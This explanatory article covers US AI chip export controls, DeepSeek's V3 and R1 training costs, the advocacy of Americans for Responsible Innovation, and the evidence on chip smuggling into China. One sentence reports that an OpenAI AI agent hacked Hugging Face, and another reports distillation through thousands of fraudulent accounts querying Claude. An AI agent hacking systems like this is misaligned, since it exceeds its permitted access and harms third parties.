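# Americans for Responsible Innovation, DeepSeek-R1 and the enforcement of US AI chip export controls

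## What did US chip rules forbid when DeepSeek released R1?

Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and the controls mainly target China. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones, and people in Washington began to disagree about what the release meant for the controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued that the government had to enforce its rules better, above all against smuggling. Others thought the controls had failed or even backfired. Dates matter to much of this dispute because the chips that a Chinese company could lawfully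 buy changed between 2022 and 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. In its first rule on AI chips, BIS gave military and human rights reasons for them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track its own citizens. BIS also cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of breaking down barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. That policy makes it hard for exporters to tell which goods will serve a military purpose, which helps explain why BIS controlled the chips themselves instead of relying only on a list of dangerous buyers.

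The rule required a licence to send the chips to China. BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants could expect a refusal, so the rule came close to a ban for Chinese AI companies.

### The 2022 rule and the H800

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it crossed two thresholds, one for processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave the chips waiting.

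The thresholds barred exports to China of Nvidia's A100, then the leading AI chip on the market, and its successor, the H100. Nvidia could make a chip lawful again by lowering either of the two measures, and it chose interconnect speed. It released the A800, a version of the A100 with a slower interconnect, in November 2022, and the H800, a similarly modified H100, in 2023. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were soon using the H800, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Nvidia declined to specify how the H800 differed from the H100, but a chip industry source in China put its transfer rate at about half that of the H100, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China*.

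*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how the government came to leave this opening. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker Nvidia chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need several years to produce a new chip for the Chinese market. They did not know that Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses that the company can blow after manufacture to switch off a defective part. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to cut their interconnect speed without reducing their processing power. The H800 needed some minor re-engineering as well.

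Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but BIS did not change the thresholds until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, including chips with little use in AI. There was little reason to smuggle chips during that time, because the legal ones were nearly as good as the banned ones. The H800 is the standard example of a rule gap, where the rules fail to cover a capable chip and it can reach China legally. More inspectors would not have stopped H800 sales before October 2023, because those sales were legal.

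### October 2023 and the H20

The revised rule dropped interconnect speed from the test. BIS now used "total processing performance", which combines a chip's calculating speed with the length of the numbers it works on, and "performance density", which divides that score by the chip's area. The rule covered any chip that scored 4,800 or more. Below that, the trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported, it covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. BIS said it made the change because chips below the old thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The H800 had kept most of the H100's processing power, so it now needed a licence for export to China.

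Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, this time reducing processing power and keeping the fast links between chips. A technical expert told Reuters, in a passage that circulated on the hardware site TechPowerUp, that the H20 had less than half the speed of the 910B, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, on one common measure of calculation, but was better at moving data between chips. Nvidia could still lawfully sell the H20 to China when R1 came out.

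| Nvidia chip | Processing power | Interconnect speed | Sale to China, as of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Full | Full | Never lawful |
| H800 | Close to the H100 | About half the H100's | Lawful until October 2023 |
| H20 | Far below the H100 | Fast | Lawful |

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration kept adding rules until its last days in office. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* recounts that in December 2024 the administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added 140 companies to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework.

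The framework dealt with chip exports to the rest of the world and changed almost nothing for direct sales to China, which earlier rules already blocked. Officials feared that Chinese organisations were renting controlled chips through foreign cloud services, or setting up shell companies in countries that could still import them. To limit this risk, the US had since 2023 required a licence for exports to some countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In one such case, after months of negotiation, the Emirati technology company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for Nvidia chips. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the framework as an attempt to replace such bargaining with standard terms.

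It sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Tier one** held 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which kept essentially unrestricted access to American chips.
- **Tier two** took in most of the world. Each country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington.
- **Tier three** consisted of adversaries and countries under US arms restrictions. The law firm Perkins Coie lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them. They could buy effectively nothing.

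Companies could get around the national caps with permission from BIS. A firm headquartered in the United States or a tier-one country, such as Amazon or Microsoft, could apply for a general permission to build data centres in most other countries. It then had to meet security requirements and keep no more than 25% of its total computing power outside tier one, and no more than 7% in any single tier-two country. American firms also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A tier-two company like G42 could apply for a similar status one country at a time. It had separate limits, and chips it acquired within them did not count against the national cap.

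The framework also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. This control had no immediate effect, because its threshold was above every existing model and it exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the scheme. Their strongest argument was that tier-two countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. The administration replied that China could not meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone export them in quantity. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the caps "an admission of the practical limits of enforcement". Even if BIS could not track every chip, it could use the caps to reduce the surplus available to smugglers.

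The AI diffusion framework could not have affected R1. Companies had 120 days before they had to comply with most of it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Compliance with the main requirements was due to start on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration dropped the framework and told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rules that mattered for DeepSeek's training runs were those of 2022 and 2023.

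### What DeepSeek built, and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm and had run its own data centres for years. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a long chain of steps before it answers. DeepSeek made it from the base version of V3, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempted maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check, and training reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. Matt Sheehan, in a discussion with a Carnegie colleague, judged R1 roughly equal to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from September 2024 (Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*). DeepSeek published R1's weights for free.

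What startled people most was the price. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which counts training time in chip-hours, one chip working for one hour. Pre-training, in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), took 2.664 million hours on H800s. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 more, and the final tuning 5,000. That makes 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 each:

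2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the hours come to about 1,361 per chip, or 57 days if every chip ran continuously.

Several design choices kept the total low. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Much of the arithmetic uses short, 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineers also arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them, which reduced the effect of the one limit that the 2022 rule had imposed on the H800.

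The $5.6 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek's engineers say it excludes their earlier research and their trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Sheehan and Winter-Levy point out that it also excludes building data centres, buying the chips and paying a large technical staff. Those costs are much larger. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s and spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. The run itself was still cheap compared with Meta's latest system at the time, which had used more than 16,000 chips.

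The $5.6 million was also the cost of V3, not R1, which much of the early coverage missed. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in Nature in September 2025, gives R1's training cost in a supplement, and the updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a breakdown. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1. With 5,000 chip-hours for preparing training data, the total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per chip-hour. The breakdown counts only H800 time, so it omits preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s. R1 was built on V3's base model, and the two together cost nearly $5.9 million.

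By this account, DeepSeek trained both models on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. But some analysts believe the company also had chips it could not have bought legally.

### The week of 27 January

Investors took a week to react to R1. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day and the company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index dropped more than 3%. Shares in power companies also fell, because investors had bet on data centres needing their electricity. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that Constellation Energy was down 20% by mid-afternoon and Vistra more than a quarter.

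The sellers reasoned that if a leading model needed far fewer chips than everyone had supposed, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. That follows only if demand for AI stays the same, and cheaper models might well increase it, as Sheehan and Winter-Levy noted the next day. Press reports also put DeepSeek's spending at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly paid to develop o1. That comparison is shaky because it sets the cost of V3's final training run against the cost of developing a different kind of model.

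Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work and said it used computing power that was "fully export control compliant", according to Fortune (2025). President Trump, a week into his second term, told House Republicans that the release should be a "wake-up call" for American industries, which needed to focus on winning. He also called a faster and cheaper way of building AI "a positive" and hoped American companies would find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions".

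## What did ARI argue, and what became of its demands?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit that campaigns on policy for emerging technologies, mainly AI. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman who also served as Under Secretary of the Army and acting Under Secretary of Defense. Export controls are one of several causes ARI pursues. In the summer of 2026, according to *In the News*, its list of press coverage, ARI also helped organise more than 200 state lawmakers against a federal plan to override state AI laws, commissioned a poll on data centres, and asked President Trump to investigate OpenAI after one of its AI agents hacked the online library Hugging Face. The standard description of ARI at the foot of its press releases names no funders.

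### Before R1

ARI wanted tighter chip controls before R1 came out. In the first of its two statements on the AI Diffusion Framework, it urged BIS to issue a strong final version that would keep advanced chips and closed model weights out of non-allied countries. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework* dates this appeal only to a Tuesday. BIS announced the framework on Monday 13 January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025), so the appeal came on 7 January at the latest and possibly in December. Carson warned then that the Chinese Communist Party would "exploit any and all loopholes" to get AI technology, and predicted that Big Tech would "whine and moan" about the new rules.

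In the second statement, *ARI Applauds New AI Export Control Framework*, Carson welcomed the finished rule as "a big step forward", saying that America's adversaries were trying to obtain its technology "through intermediary countries". He compared advanced AI to missile blueprints, which he said the United States would never send to countries that work with China. He also thought the job was unfinished because export controls did not yet account for open models.

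R1 appeared a week later. It cannot have been the origin of ARI's position, though it could serve as new evidence for it.

### The argument about DeepSeek

There is no known statement by ARI about R1 from January 2025. The earliest known ARI text that mentions DeepSeek is a letter of 11 April, nearly twelve weeks after the release. The four steps below therefore reconstruct ARI's argument from its other statements, and ARI may have put the case differently at the time.

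1. China's AI companies are short of advanced chips, and this shortage is the main thing holding them back. Carson called access to chips "the bottleneck" in April 2025, according to MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*.
2. China obtains American chips in spite of the rules. Carson had spoken of intermediary countries in January, and in May he spoke of "leaks".
3. R1 showed what a Chinese company could do with such chips. In the April letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had made significant advances with "even fewer resources", and treated this as a warning about what much larger purchases would allow.
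4. BIS must therefore enforce its rules harder.

R1 is direct evidence only for the third step. It supports the second only if DeepSeek used chips it could not have bought lawfully. DeepSeek says it trained on H800s, which were lawful to buy until October 2023.

R1 also makes the first step harder to defend. If DeepSeek could nearly match the best American models with about 2,000 H800s, a shortage of chips looks like less of an obstacle than Carson suggested. The April letter outlines a reply, which is that a company able to do so much with a few chips would do more with many. That is plausible, since more efficient methods make each additional chip more useful. But it is a reason to worry about every capable chip that reaches China, including those Nvidia sells there legally, so using R1 to argue for tougher enforcement requires separate evidence of smuggling.

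Other groups made the connection explicitly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, for instance, called for a technological overhaul of BIS. ARI next asked for a new restriction.

### The H20: banned, then allowed again

Carson addressed the April letter to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s, which ARI estimated at more than a million chips. Carson asked BIS to declare that the H20 fell under export controls, bring the restriction forward so that Nvidia could not fill the rush orders, and give the industry a clear compliance timetable. All three requests addressed a gap in the rules, since the Chinese companies could legally stock up before a ban.

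ARI's case against the H20 rested on inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. The H20 has reduced processing power but a lot of fast memory, and ARI cited experts who considered it significantly more powerful than the H100 for inference. Reasoning models such as R1 require a lot of inference because their answers are so long, and the reinforcement learning used to train them does too. A chip that looked weak under a rule based on processing power could therefore be very useful to a company hoping to repeat what DeepSeek had done.

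Carson also argued that banning the H20 would give Washington some trade leverage over China, which had just restricted exports of rare earths. This is in tension with the national security argument, because a government that treats a restriction as leverage may later lift it in exchange for concessions.

The Commerce Department confirmed on 15 April that it would require licences for H20 exports. MacKenzie reported in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s* that Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, called this "a smart move". ARI had got what it asked for within four days, but its letter probably had little influence on the decision. Carson himself had mentioned earlier statements in which the administration signalled that it meant to restrict the chip, and Chinese companies were rushing to buy it because they expected restrictions.

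The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration decided to let sales resume, and on 28 July Carson and 19 others wrote to Lutnick to object. The co-signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass. They gave four main reasons:

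- **AI progress.** Chinese labs had begun ordering H20s in bulk after DeepSeek's release, and the signatories expected them to build their next generation of models on the chip.
- **Supply.** Making H20s takes many of the same components and factories as making Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest line, which had reportedly sold out until the last quarter of 2025. One forecast suggested that American data centres would need 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030.
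- **The military.** Under military-civil fusion, the signatories expected the Chinese armed forces to use both the H20 and the models it supports. They cited a US official's allegation that DeepSeek had helped China's military and intelligence services.
- **Credibility.** Backing down would confuse allies and encourage China to press for more. It might also prompt similar demands from the 24 other countries that needed licences for such chips.

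The supply argument would count against selling chips to any foreign customer, as Carson more or less acknowledged when he said in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Includes US First AI Chip Sales Provision* that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. can't use". It had little to do with DeepSeek and nothing to do with smuggling.

The signatories wanted the administration to restore the ban, but it refused. Trump instead allowed the sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but Chinese President Xi Jinping then said he was not interested in buying.

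ARI also took the supply argument to Congress, backing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The act was neither a ban nor an enforcement measure. The Senate passed it in autumn 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, and Carson called it "a major win", according to ARI's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. The act then stalled, and the law firm Mayer Brown still listed it as pending in January 2026.

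### The H200 and distillation

ARI next worried that the administration would allow exports of chips more powerful than the H20. In autumn 2025 it announced on Bluesky that it had sent the administration a memo against exporting Blackwell chips to China. On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could ship the H200, which is between the H20 and Blackwell in power, to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. It rated Blackwell about 1.5 times faster than the H200 for training and five times faster for inference, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*.

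BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that BIS would now judge applications for the H200 and less powerful chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Applicants had to meet a long list of conditions, including testing of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States. The total processing performance sent to China had to stay below half of what the company shipped to American customers, and the seller had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders. Exporters also had to submit their customers' procedures for keeping banned parties from using the chips remotely.

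This was largely a defeat for ARI. Since April 2025 it had mainly argued that the United States should not sell China chips as good as the H20, and official policy was now further from that position than when ARI started. But the conditions on American supply partly met what ARI had sought through the GAIN AI Act, and Blackwell chips were too powerful to qualify for the more lenient review.

In April 2026 ARI tried again, this time citing distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had just accused China and other foreign countries of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Gastfriend wrote to the office's director, Michael Kratsios, asking for a ban on exports of advanced chips that would help China do this, according to Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China*.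 In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, and OpenAI had told a House committee that it saw signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

Gastfriend argued that a company that has collected another model's answers still needs chips to train a new model on them, and more chips to run it. That is true, but distillation is attractive partly because it saves a developer much of the work of building a strong model from scratch. Fewer chips would slow distillation without ending it, as Defense One also concluded.

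No H200s had reached China by the time Gastfriend wrote. Lutnick said that Beijing had not let Chinese companies buy them. This was the second time the Chinese government had held up a sale that ARI had failed to persuade the US government to stop. The US permission remained in place, and in July the South China Morning Post still listed it among Trump's moves to loosen restrictions.

### Demands for enforcement

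ARI made fewer demands to enforce existing rules, and they were less specific about what BIS should do. The first came in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced it would repeal the AI Diffusion Framework. ARI had campaigned for the framework, yet Carson's response was mild. He called it "an important step forward" and asked the administration to plug "all the leaks" through which adversaries were getting American AI technology, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*. Commerce officials promised to enforce the existing rules strictly and to put new controls on countries with a history of diverting chips to China.

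That promise mattered more because the framework was going. Without its caps on chip imports, more depended on BIS and prosecutors catching individual cases.

ARI's clearest call for enforcement followed that summer, probably in August. The Financial Times had found that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China that year despite the restrictions. ARI asked the leaders of three congressional committees to hold a hearing on the smuggling and on Nvidia's part in it, as MacKenzie, in *ARI to Congress*, described. It wanted them to establish:

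- whether Nvidia knew about the illegal diversion and resale of its chips, or could see it happening;
- what the company had done to monitor the black market;
- what responsibility American companies have to keep their chips from banned users.

Carson said the scale of the trade was hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim to have found "no evidence" of diversion. ARI also cited a case from the same week, in which the Justice Department said it had arrested two people accused of illegally sending China chips worth tens of millions of dollars. According to an affidavit, they had set up a shell company soon after the 2022 controls came in. ARI argued that the company's transactions should have raised several of the red flags that BIS publishes to help exporters spot suspicious buyers.

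This demand fits the fourth step of the argument better than anything ARI wrote about the H20, because it concerned chips that were already illegal to send to China. But ARI based it on the newspaper's findings and the criminal case, not on R1, and focused mainly on what Nvidia knew.

The Senate Banking Committee, one of the three that ARI had written to, questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This was about 16 months after the letter, and there is no sign that ARI's request led to it.

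### The bills of 2026

By July 2026, ARI was asking Congress for wider restrictions and better enforcement. It endorsed three bills that senators were adding to the next NDAA, according to ARI's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

| Bill | What it would do | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Restrict exports of advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries | Limits on legal sales |
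| Chip Security Act | Require security mechanisms that detect chip smuggling | Enforcement |
| MATCH Act | Stop China from getting advanced chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers | Wider controls |

The first bill dealt with the president's power to relax restrictions whenever he chose, which had defeated ARI over the H20 and H200. A House version from December 2025 would have made the government notify Congress 30 days before issuing a licence to export advanced chips to China, much as it does for arms sales. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the Senate bill, presented it as support for the president. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the bill writes Trump's own restrictions on the most advanced chips into law.

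Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the measures and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Including the measures in the Senate's text did not make them law, and the GAIN AI Act had reached the same stage a year earlier.

ARI's endorsement of the three bills is its latest known position on chips. In August it published a general framework for governing AI, and in September it launched a campaign on AI policy in all 50 states. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop foreign users from getting around the controls by renting chips in third-country data centres, according to its *News and Updates*. Officials had raised the same problem when they wrote the AI Diffusion Framework.

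## Did DeepSeek depend on smuggled chips, and could enforcement have stopped it?

ARI's argument works only if smuggling made a difference to DeepSeek. For V3 and R1, the models that set off the dispute, there is no public proof that it did. The evidence is stronger that DeepSeek owned some banned chips and trained a later model on smuggled ones, but it comes largely from anonymous sources.

### The chips behind V3 and R1

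DeepSeek says it trained both models on H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is detailed, but DeepSeek had an obvious reason not to mention banned chips. The report also gives no purchase date for the H800s, which matters because shipping an H800 to China without a licence after October 2023 was as illegal as shipping an H100. The only evidence that DeepSeek bought them legally is Nvidia's statement to Reuters in June 2025 that it had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*.

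Outside researchers have tested the claim only by calculation. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found "no technical evidence" that the company had evaded export controls. The researchers calculated that DeepSeek's training methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but they could not confirm that DeepSeek had used that hardware. Testing this directly would have required buying H800s, reproducing DeepSeek's low-level chip code and checking for a speedup of about 45 times, which they considered too slow and expensive. They thought investigators would do better to examine a company's power consumption, materials and staffing.

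The calculation shows that DeepSeek's figures were possible, which some people had thought they were not. It cannot rule out other chips, since a method that works on H800s would work at least as well on H100s. It is very hard to tell from a finished model which hardware trained it, so the lack of technical evidence that DeepSeek used other chips only weakly supports its account.

In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted a statement in internal Nvidia records that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Nvidia's staff had probably copied this from DeepSeek's own abstract, which contains the same words. The records are more useful for showing that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, because people doing that work would probably have known which chip they were tuning for. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar,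 a fierce critic of both companies, also attributed R1's performance to H800s, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

### What else DeepSeek owned

A company can train one model on lawful chips and still have banned ones in its data centres. The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's whole stock, made by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in early 2025, is about 60,000 Nvidia chips. That total includes 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which covers the H100, H800 and H20.

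| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | When Nvidia could lawfully sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

These numbers are SemiAnalysis's estimates, not purchase records. Even if they are right, DeepSeek could have bought five-sixths of its chips legally. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, had made a far more serious claim, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. His figure is easy to confuse with SemiAnalysis's own figure of 50,000.

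The House Select Committee on China said in April 2025 that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export to China. "Currently restricted" was accurate, but by then the restrictions covered every chip in the table, including those DeepSeek could have bought lawfully years before. The committee relied on SemiAnalysis for its numbers, so its report is not a second source for them.

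The committee also pointed to Singapore, where prosecutors had charged three people over what the committee described as illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The charge was fraud, and the link to Nvidia chips came from press reports. A fraud charge does not establish where the servers went, though the court case could eventually provide better evidence than any estimate.

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. The official said the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded. Three other anonymous sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. Tom's Hardware reported Nvidia's denial alongside these claims, but Nvidia was describing the chips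 DeepSeek had "used", so the denial does not rule out that DeepSeek owned others.

DeepSeek therefore probably had some H100s. They may have contributed indirectly to V3 and R1, because the published cost of V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs, and nobody outside the company knows which chips it used for them.

### The Blackwell allegations

The accusations about later models are more serious, because Nvidia has never been allowed to sell Blackwell chips to China. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. Its unnamed sources said the chips had first gone to data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

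In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official, also unnamed, similarly said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew and did not explain how DeepSeek had acquired the chips. Deccan Herald reported that Nvidia declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The Chinese embassy objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not address the allegation.

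The official may have had good intelligence, and the claim was unusually specific. But neither account came with documents, and the second may draw on the same information as the first. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs of American chips from the model, so outsiders could not check the claim by examining the model. If the claim is true, this is the kind of case ARI had in mind, where better enforcement could have denied DeepSeek the hardware. However, the claim concerns a model released more than a year after R1.

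### What a better rule would have done to V3

BIS could have made V3 harder to train by closing the H800 gap sooner. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by two researchers at the American policy institute, argues that DeepSeek would then have had to use H20s. It puts the H20's computing performance at 6.7 times below that of the H100, which the H800 roughly matched. On that figure alone, DeepSeek could have kept the same number of chips and waited longer, or kept to the same schedule with more chips:

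57 days × 6.7 ≈ 380 days on 2,048 chips

2,048 chips × 6.7 ≈ 13,700 chips for 57 days

A year's delay would have mattered a great deal in this industry. But 13,700 is less than half the number of H20s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek owned by early 2025. If DeepSeek had enough of them in time, the better rule would have made V3 more expensive without preventing it.

This estimate is crude, and could be too high or too low. The factor of 6.7 reflects only computing speed and ignores the H20's fast memory and fast links between chips, so the real slowdown would probably have been smaller, especially for R1, because reinforcement learning involves so much inference. But spreading a job over nearly seven times as many chips means more communication between them and more breakdowns. The estimate also leaves out the failed experiments before the final run, which would have been slower too, and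 the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek could have fallen back on.

RAND lists smuggling among the weaknesses that DeepSeek exploited and wants BIS to have more technical staff. But its argument about V3 concerns how Commerce wrote the rule, not how Commerce enforced it.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

Chip smuggling into China is a large trade, whether or not DeepSeek needed it. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) drew on reports by six news outlets and on Chinese online marketplaces, where the researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data "patchy and likely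 unreliable".

The researchers then simulated two smuggling routes, one using small resellers and the other using larger cloud companies as fronts. They did not know how many fronts existed or how much each one bought, so they assigned a range of plausible values to each, ran the model many times with different combinations, and used the spread of results as their estimate. The estimate extrapolates from known cases, and the range is wide because so little is known about the rest.

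CNAS also compared smuggled chips with the other computing power that China acquired in 2024, including Huawei's chips and lawfully exported H20s. Its median estimates were that smuggling supplied 10% of the new capacity for training models, with a range of 1% to 40%, and 6% of the new capacity for running them. If the median for training is right, stopping all smuggling would have left China with about 90% of its new training capacity. But some of that remainder also resulted from weak enforcement. RAND notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of chip dies for Huawei in violation of the controls.

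Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a later and higher estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined, which she equates to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told her that prosecutors and journalists had exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Those schemes set a minimum, since others may remain hidden. Feldgoise did not know whether the hidden share was 50%, which would make the true volume twice what investigators have found, or 90%, which would make it ten times.

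### Prosecutions and Megaspeed

In the largest known case, made public in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. CNAS describes an order in which a smuggler handled $120 million worth of servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, though newer ones would cost more. If prosecutors prove the case and even a fifth of the trade took place in 2024, the bottom of CNAS's range is too low.

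ARI's Chris MacKenzie praised the administration for "cracking down" and said Nvidia had denied for years that there was any evidence of smuggling, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. Nvidia called the existing enforcement "rigorous and effective".

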